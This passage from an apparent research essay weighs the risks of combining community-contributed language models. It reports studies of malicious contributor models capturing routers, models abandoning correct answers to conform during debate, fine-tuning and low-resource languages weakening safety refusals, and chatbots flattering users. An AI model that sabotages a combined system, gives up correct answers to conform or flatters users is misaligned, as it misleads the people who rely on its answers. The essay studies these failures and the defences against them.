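The largest relative fall under routing was 73%. The malicious models made up a quarter of the pool, but the router sent them 82% to 93% of the questions. The router relied on descriptions written by contributors, and the system returned the chosen model's answer without checking it. The two methods that drew on the whole pool lost almost nothing. But even before the attack, they were much worse than routing at declining requests, so a system that resists attack isn't necessarily safe.

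Some of the same researchers ran a broader test in *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026). They added one malicious model to five specialist models and tried eight ways of combining them on ten sets of questions. In the worst cases, average scores fell by 22% with one router and 35% with another. They fell by at most 7% when the models exchanged text. Averaging the models' next-word probabilities didn't lower scores overall, because each model has only a small share in the result. But combining models more closely isn't always safer, because one such method exaggerates the difference between the best and worst models' predictions. Its accuracy in school mathematics fell from 56.5% to 22.0% with one type of malicious model.

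Yang and colleagues then had an outside model score the contributors' first answers and switch off the contributors with the lowest scores. This restored about 97% of the original performance on average and worked better than having the contributors identify suspicious models among themselves.

However, a supervisor has to recognise a good answer. If it can't read polite Javanese (*krama*), it may give a correct letter a low score and switch off the only model able to write one. Reward models have shown biases against African American English. The test included no specialist in a small language.

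A company that makes its own model doesn't have to accept models from strangers, and it can vet its staff. But if its model is faulty or someone tampers with it, the fault reaches every user, and the service has no independent model to compare it with.

### One contributor with many copies

A contributor can also gain influence without giving wrong answers. Feng and colleagues replaced some of eight varied models with copies of a single model that took consistent positions on questions about values. They rated the combined system's position on a scale from −2 to 2 and calculated

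skew = (new position − original position) / (copied model's position − original position)

A skew of 0 means that the copies changed nothing, and 1 means that the system fully adopted their position.

| Copies among the eight models | Routing | Ranking and fusing | Revising | Model Swarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
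| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

In Feng and colleagues' test, the number of copies one actor contributed hardly mattered. A single copy, no more than any contributor's fair share, was enough to capture routing, and Model Swarms, which searches for one good set of weights, moved no further with seven copies than with one. A limit of one model per contributor would therefore not have prevented the result. Feng and colleagues conclude that one actor with many copies can capture methods that select an answer, while methods that combine models more deeply resist better. But their test is stronger evidence of which methods favoured this model than of the effects of flooding a pool with copies.

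Ranking and fusing resisted the malicious models but not this one, perhaps because a ranker can detect wrong answers more easily than one-sided answers.

By the same measure, a single company's model is always fully captured, since it contains no one else's contributions. But its users at least know which company made it, while users of a combined system may not notice that one contributor now decides most of the answers.

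### The conflict between capture and outvoting

Routing a question to a Javanese group's model can preserve a local answer that averaging would lose, but routing is also the method a bad contributor can most easily exploit. Both effects arise because routing lets one model determine the answer. If a system instead averages the probabilities from eight equally weighted models, no single model can change an answer's probability by more than 12.5 percentage points. This limit applies equally to a saboteur and to the only model that knows the local custom.

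Changing the weights doesn't remove the conflict, because any weight that lets the specialist win would let an attacker in its place win too. The organiser needs outside evidence about which model to trust on which questions. If someone paid them, Javanese speakers could supply this evidence by testing the models.

A majority vote among models often overrules the one that is right. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models on three sets of questions. In every trio, at least one other model correctly answered a question that the strongest model got wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would always have beaten the strongest model. But a majority vote beat the strongest model in only 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of trios on the three sets. The other two models outvoted a correct answer from the strongest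 model 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as they corrected a wrong one.

Kim identified the strongest model using the same questions on which he compared it with voting, which gives that model an advantage. When he used half the questions to identify it and the other half for the comparison, voting won in about 16%, 13% and 3% of trios. The organiser may not know which model is strongest, especially for a small language.

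The risk may grow when models share a base and make similar mistakes. *RAL2M* (2026) warns that several weaker models can outvote a strong one if their answers are highly correlated.

Letting a minority of models veto an output can stop some bad answers. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models judged whether other models' outputs were valid. Rejecting an output when only four of them objected reduced the largest error from 14.8% under a simple majority to 2.8%. But a veto doesn't supply a better answer. A lone specialist model would also be three votes short of a veto, and four malicious models could block every output.

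### What happens to minority answers in discussion

In experiments where models discuss a question, they often just converge on an answer, although a specialist might have explained why the others were wrong. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from different providers judge whether computer programs were correct, then showed each model the others' verdicts and part of their reasoning. In the 291 cases where every model gave a usable answer throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

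Before the discussion, at least one model disagreed with the others in two-thirds of the cases the panel got wrong. After three rounds, every wrong verdict was unanimous, so a person who checked only disputed cases would have found none of the errors. Asking the models to look again without seeing any other verdicts produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity, so peer pressure was not the whole cause.

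Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a mathematical explanation of when a correct minority survives. When nearly everyone starts out wrong, the share of agents that privately hold the right answer is multiplied in each round by

growth = 1 − *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × γ

*c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view, *a* is how often such an agent then adopts the majority's answer as its own, and γ measures how far open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. The correct minority grows if *c* is below γ/(γ + *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the limit is about 0.55. If agents hide their views 40% of the time, the minority grows by 16% a round, and at 70% it shrinks by 17% a round.

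Tests with nine models fit this pattern. When agents were told to answer honestly, they hid their views less and discussion helped more. Telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effect. Turning off step-by-step reasoning also helped, because models that reasoned were more likely to adopt the majority's answer.

However, honest agents may still lose a correct answer about a local custom. Mansuri and colleagues assume that agents who reconsider usually reach the right answer, which makes γ positive. If the other models know nothing about *krama*, they might reach the wrong answer 70% of the time when they reconsider. In the same example, γ would then be −0.4, and the minority would shrink by at least 40% a round even if every agent spoke openly.

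Some evidence favours discussion. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025), pairs of small models debated stories about etiquette in 75 countries, and a larger model settled any remaining disagreement. Debate was more accurate than the single models in 20 of 21 pairings, and accuracy became more equal between cultural groups. This may be partly because an agent with only one partner faces no majority, so the limit in Mansuri and colleagues' theory doesn't arise. The models also received the relevant custom before the debate, so the experiment tested whether they could apply a rule of etiquette, not whether a model with the rule could change the answers of models without it. The larger model scored 79.2% on its own, about the same as the best debates.

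*Silent Dissent* (2026) found that, in all four models tested, agents that abandoned a correct answer to join the majority still internally represented the premise behind the correct answer. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports conformity rates of 64% to 94% across eight models. An organiser could therefore record each model's answer before any discussion and look for cases where the minority was right.

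That search is difficult. Shu describes work by He and colleagues in which a model read the whole debate and decided whether to overturn the majority. Only 42.7% of its changes were correct, compared with 81.2% for a more cautious system trained for the task. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a method that examines the point where the models' reasoning diverges. In school mathematics, it recovered 65% of the cases where a minority was right, against 7% for a model acting as an ordinary judge. The mathematics result may not carry over to questions such as how a Javanese nephew should address his uncle, because logic can't settle them the way a program can check a step in arithmetic.

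Contested questions may have no single right answer, so the aim is to keep legitimate disagreement visible. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave copies of one model different facts and opposing opinions about ethical dilemmas and news. After three rounds of deliberation, copies of GPT-4.1 had lost 54% to 73% of the facts that mattered most to the issue. Copies of the newer Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost 22% to 38%. A company that runs several copies of its own model can therefore lose minority considerations too.

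Using different models seems to help here. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) assigned seven agents value perspectives, such as security or simplicity, and had them rank policy options after reading a debate. When the agents ran on different small models instead of the same one, a measure of concentration in their first choices fell from 70.9% to 46.1% for child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% for housing. But three agents with the same assigned perspective also behaved differently, so some of the extra disagreement must come from the models' quirks rather than their assigned values.

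### Safeguards after a small team adapts a model

Large developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training by a small team can weaken this behavior, even when the team means no harm. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared publicly available adaptations with the models they came from. Eight variants of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the official instruction-trained version. One of the eight was Meta's base model, which had never received that training. Excluding the base model, the average loss was 3.1 points. Four variants of a small Qwen model showed no average loss.

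The differences between teams were much larger than these averages. One Llama variant lost 14 points, while Vikhr-Instruct, adapted for Russian, gained 6. Some variants were intentionally unsafe, so we can't treat the average as the effect of ordinary adaptation. Scores for general knowledge and reasoning fell by an average of 9.5 points, more than safety scores did.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, one of which found that training a model on a new language can weaken its safeguards even when all the examples are harmless. A Javanese group could therefore make its model more dangerous just by teaching it Javanese. It would also struggle to find out, because most languages outside the widely used ones have few safety tests, and African languages have fewer still than other regions' small languages. One test run may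 not be enough either, since safety scores can change with details as small as the random seed (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025).

Large companies' models have the same weakness in these languages. In 2023, harmful requests in languages with little text online got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages. In Hausa, OpenAI's more recent open-weights model GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products as safe for people, according to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues.

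Regional developers have sometimes built better safety filters. SEALGuard, a filter for Southeast Asian languages trained partly on locally sourced examples, was 48% more successful at stopping harmful requests than Meta's Llama Guard. Another filter, made for Singapore, beat commercial ones, and its developers found that translating the training examples made it worse. Open contribution could therefore improve safety in small languages if someone pays for filters as well as models.

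Fixes reach users more slowly when many groups are responsible for them. A company can fix a model on its own servers for all users at once. When the developer of an open-weights model fixes a fault, every group that adapted an earlier version has to notice the fix and apply it, and some volunteer projects will have ended by then.

Han and Takahashi propose a patch that could make this easier. They extract a small change to the weights from the original safe model and add it to models adapted from that original, without further training. On the Llama variants, the patch raised safety by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss, with little effect on general ability or needless refusals. On the Qwen variants, the gains came with sharper trade-offs. One patch per family could cover many community models, but a speaker of each language would still need to check that the patch works in that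 language.

### Dependence on a few base models

Most of the models in the participation study were adaptations of Qwen 2.5 or Llama 3.1. Contributors to the adaptations had a say in what they added, but Alibaba and Meta had already decided what data the base models were trained on, which languages they handle well and how they split text into tokens.

A shared base doesn't make all the models alike. Feng and colleagues estimated how many fully independent models would show as much variety as their 32. The estimate was about 20 for two collections of open-ended requests and about 9 for a third. Answers from different models also matched less often than repeated answers from the same model. But models that give varied answers can still lack the same knowledge. If neither base model learned *krama*, the dozens of models adapted from them may write letters that are all different but all wrong.

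The companies could also stop releasing weights or change the licence for future versions. Small developers can protect themselves by switching to another company's base model, as AI Singapore has done. They can also keep running a copy they have already downloaded, whereas users of a company's online service lose a model when the company retires it. Keeping an old copy preserves a community's service, but the copy will fall behind newer models.

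### Who is responsible when a combined system causes harm

If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the user needs to know who to hold responsible. With a single provider, responsibility usually starts with the company. In a combined system, it could lie with the maker of the base model, the group that adapted it, the organiser who combined the parts or the charity that offered the service. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that open contribution complicates accountability and leave shared responsibility to future work.

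The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever puts it on the market, to document the model, give information to developers who build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model poses what the law calls systemic risk.

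Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations. A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification.

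Few community projects would reach this level. At a typical working speed, the 6,000 chip-hours that AI Singapore used for the larger SEA-LION v4.8 model amount to roughly 10²² operations, less than a third of the fallback threshold. The rule spares small teams a lot of paperwork, but it also means that someone can weaken a model's safeguards without becoming a new provider. Computation is an especially poor measure for merging, which can change a model's behaviour with almost no training. Anyone who offers a finished AI system has separate duties, which are stricter for uses that the law classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants.

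Compensation falls under other laws, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a finished product and the maker of a defective component can both be liable, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either. Developers who supply free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, so a volunteer group could give a model away with little risk of these claims. A company that built the model into its product or paid service would not be exempt.

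This gives businesses a reason to test contributed models, though it may also lead them to reject models from small groups that can't afford thorough testing. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so harmful medical advice might lead to a claim, but a letter that offended a relative would not. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical reasons make this excessively difficult to prove. That could help someone harmed by a merged model, since tracing a fault to one contributor may be impossible.

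### Models that only confirm their users' views

If people can choose among many models, they may choose those that agree with them. A router that learns from users' approval could pick these models for them. Researchers have already found flattery in some chatbots, which suggests that this could happen.

However, combined systems may be better at showing users every side of a question, which some respondents in the PRISM survey wanted. Feng and colleagues' systems improved on a test that rewards presenting several sides of a question about values as the pool grew from 8 to 32 models. None of this evidence shows what happens to people's opinions after months of using a model that agrees with them.

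A single company can cause the same problem, because one conditional model can flatter millions of people with different views by agreeing with each of them. The company could reduce this for everyone by changing that model, and outsiders would have only one model to test. With a thousand independent models, someone will probably always offer one that agrees with the user. But if the only model is slanted, all its users get the same slant and can't switch to another.

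### Second-class service for small communities

A large company could also use a community model as an excuse to stop improving its own model's Javanese. If it sent all Javanese requests to a local group's model, someone who wanted a letter might get a better one, but someone asking about science could get a worse answer, because leading general models have beaten regional ones in science by a wide margin. Community projects, including Te Hiku Media, also often depend on temporary funding.

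So far, large companies don't seem to have stopped supporting small languages because others were working on them. Claude's Yoruba and Google's Māori pronunciation both improved while local groups were building their own data and tools. We can't tell whether the companies would have done more without these projects, but the evidence is at least as consistent with cooperation or pressure as with neglect.

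Some users also get second-class service within a single company's range of models. Anthropic's cheapest model, for example, still lags further behind in Yoruba than its strongest does. The problem could get worse if governments or funders let a company count a donation to a community project as serving that community. To prevent this, they could require the company to publish its own results in each language, on tests that speakers have approved, even if a community model exists.
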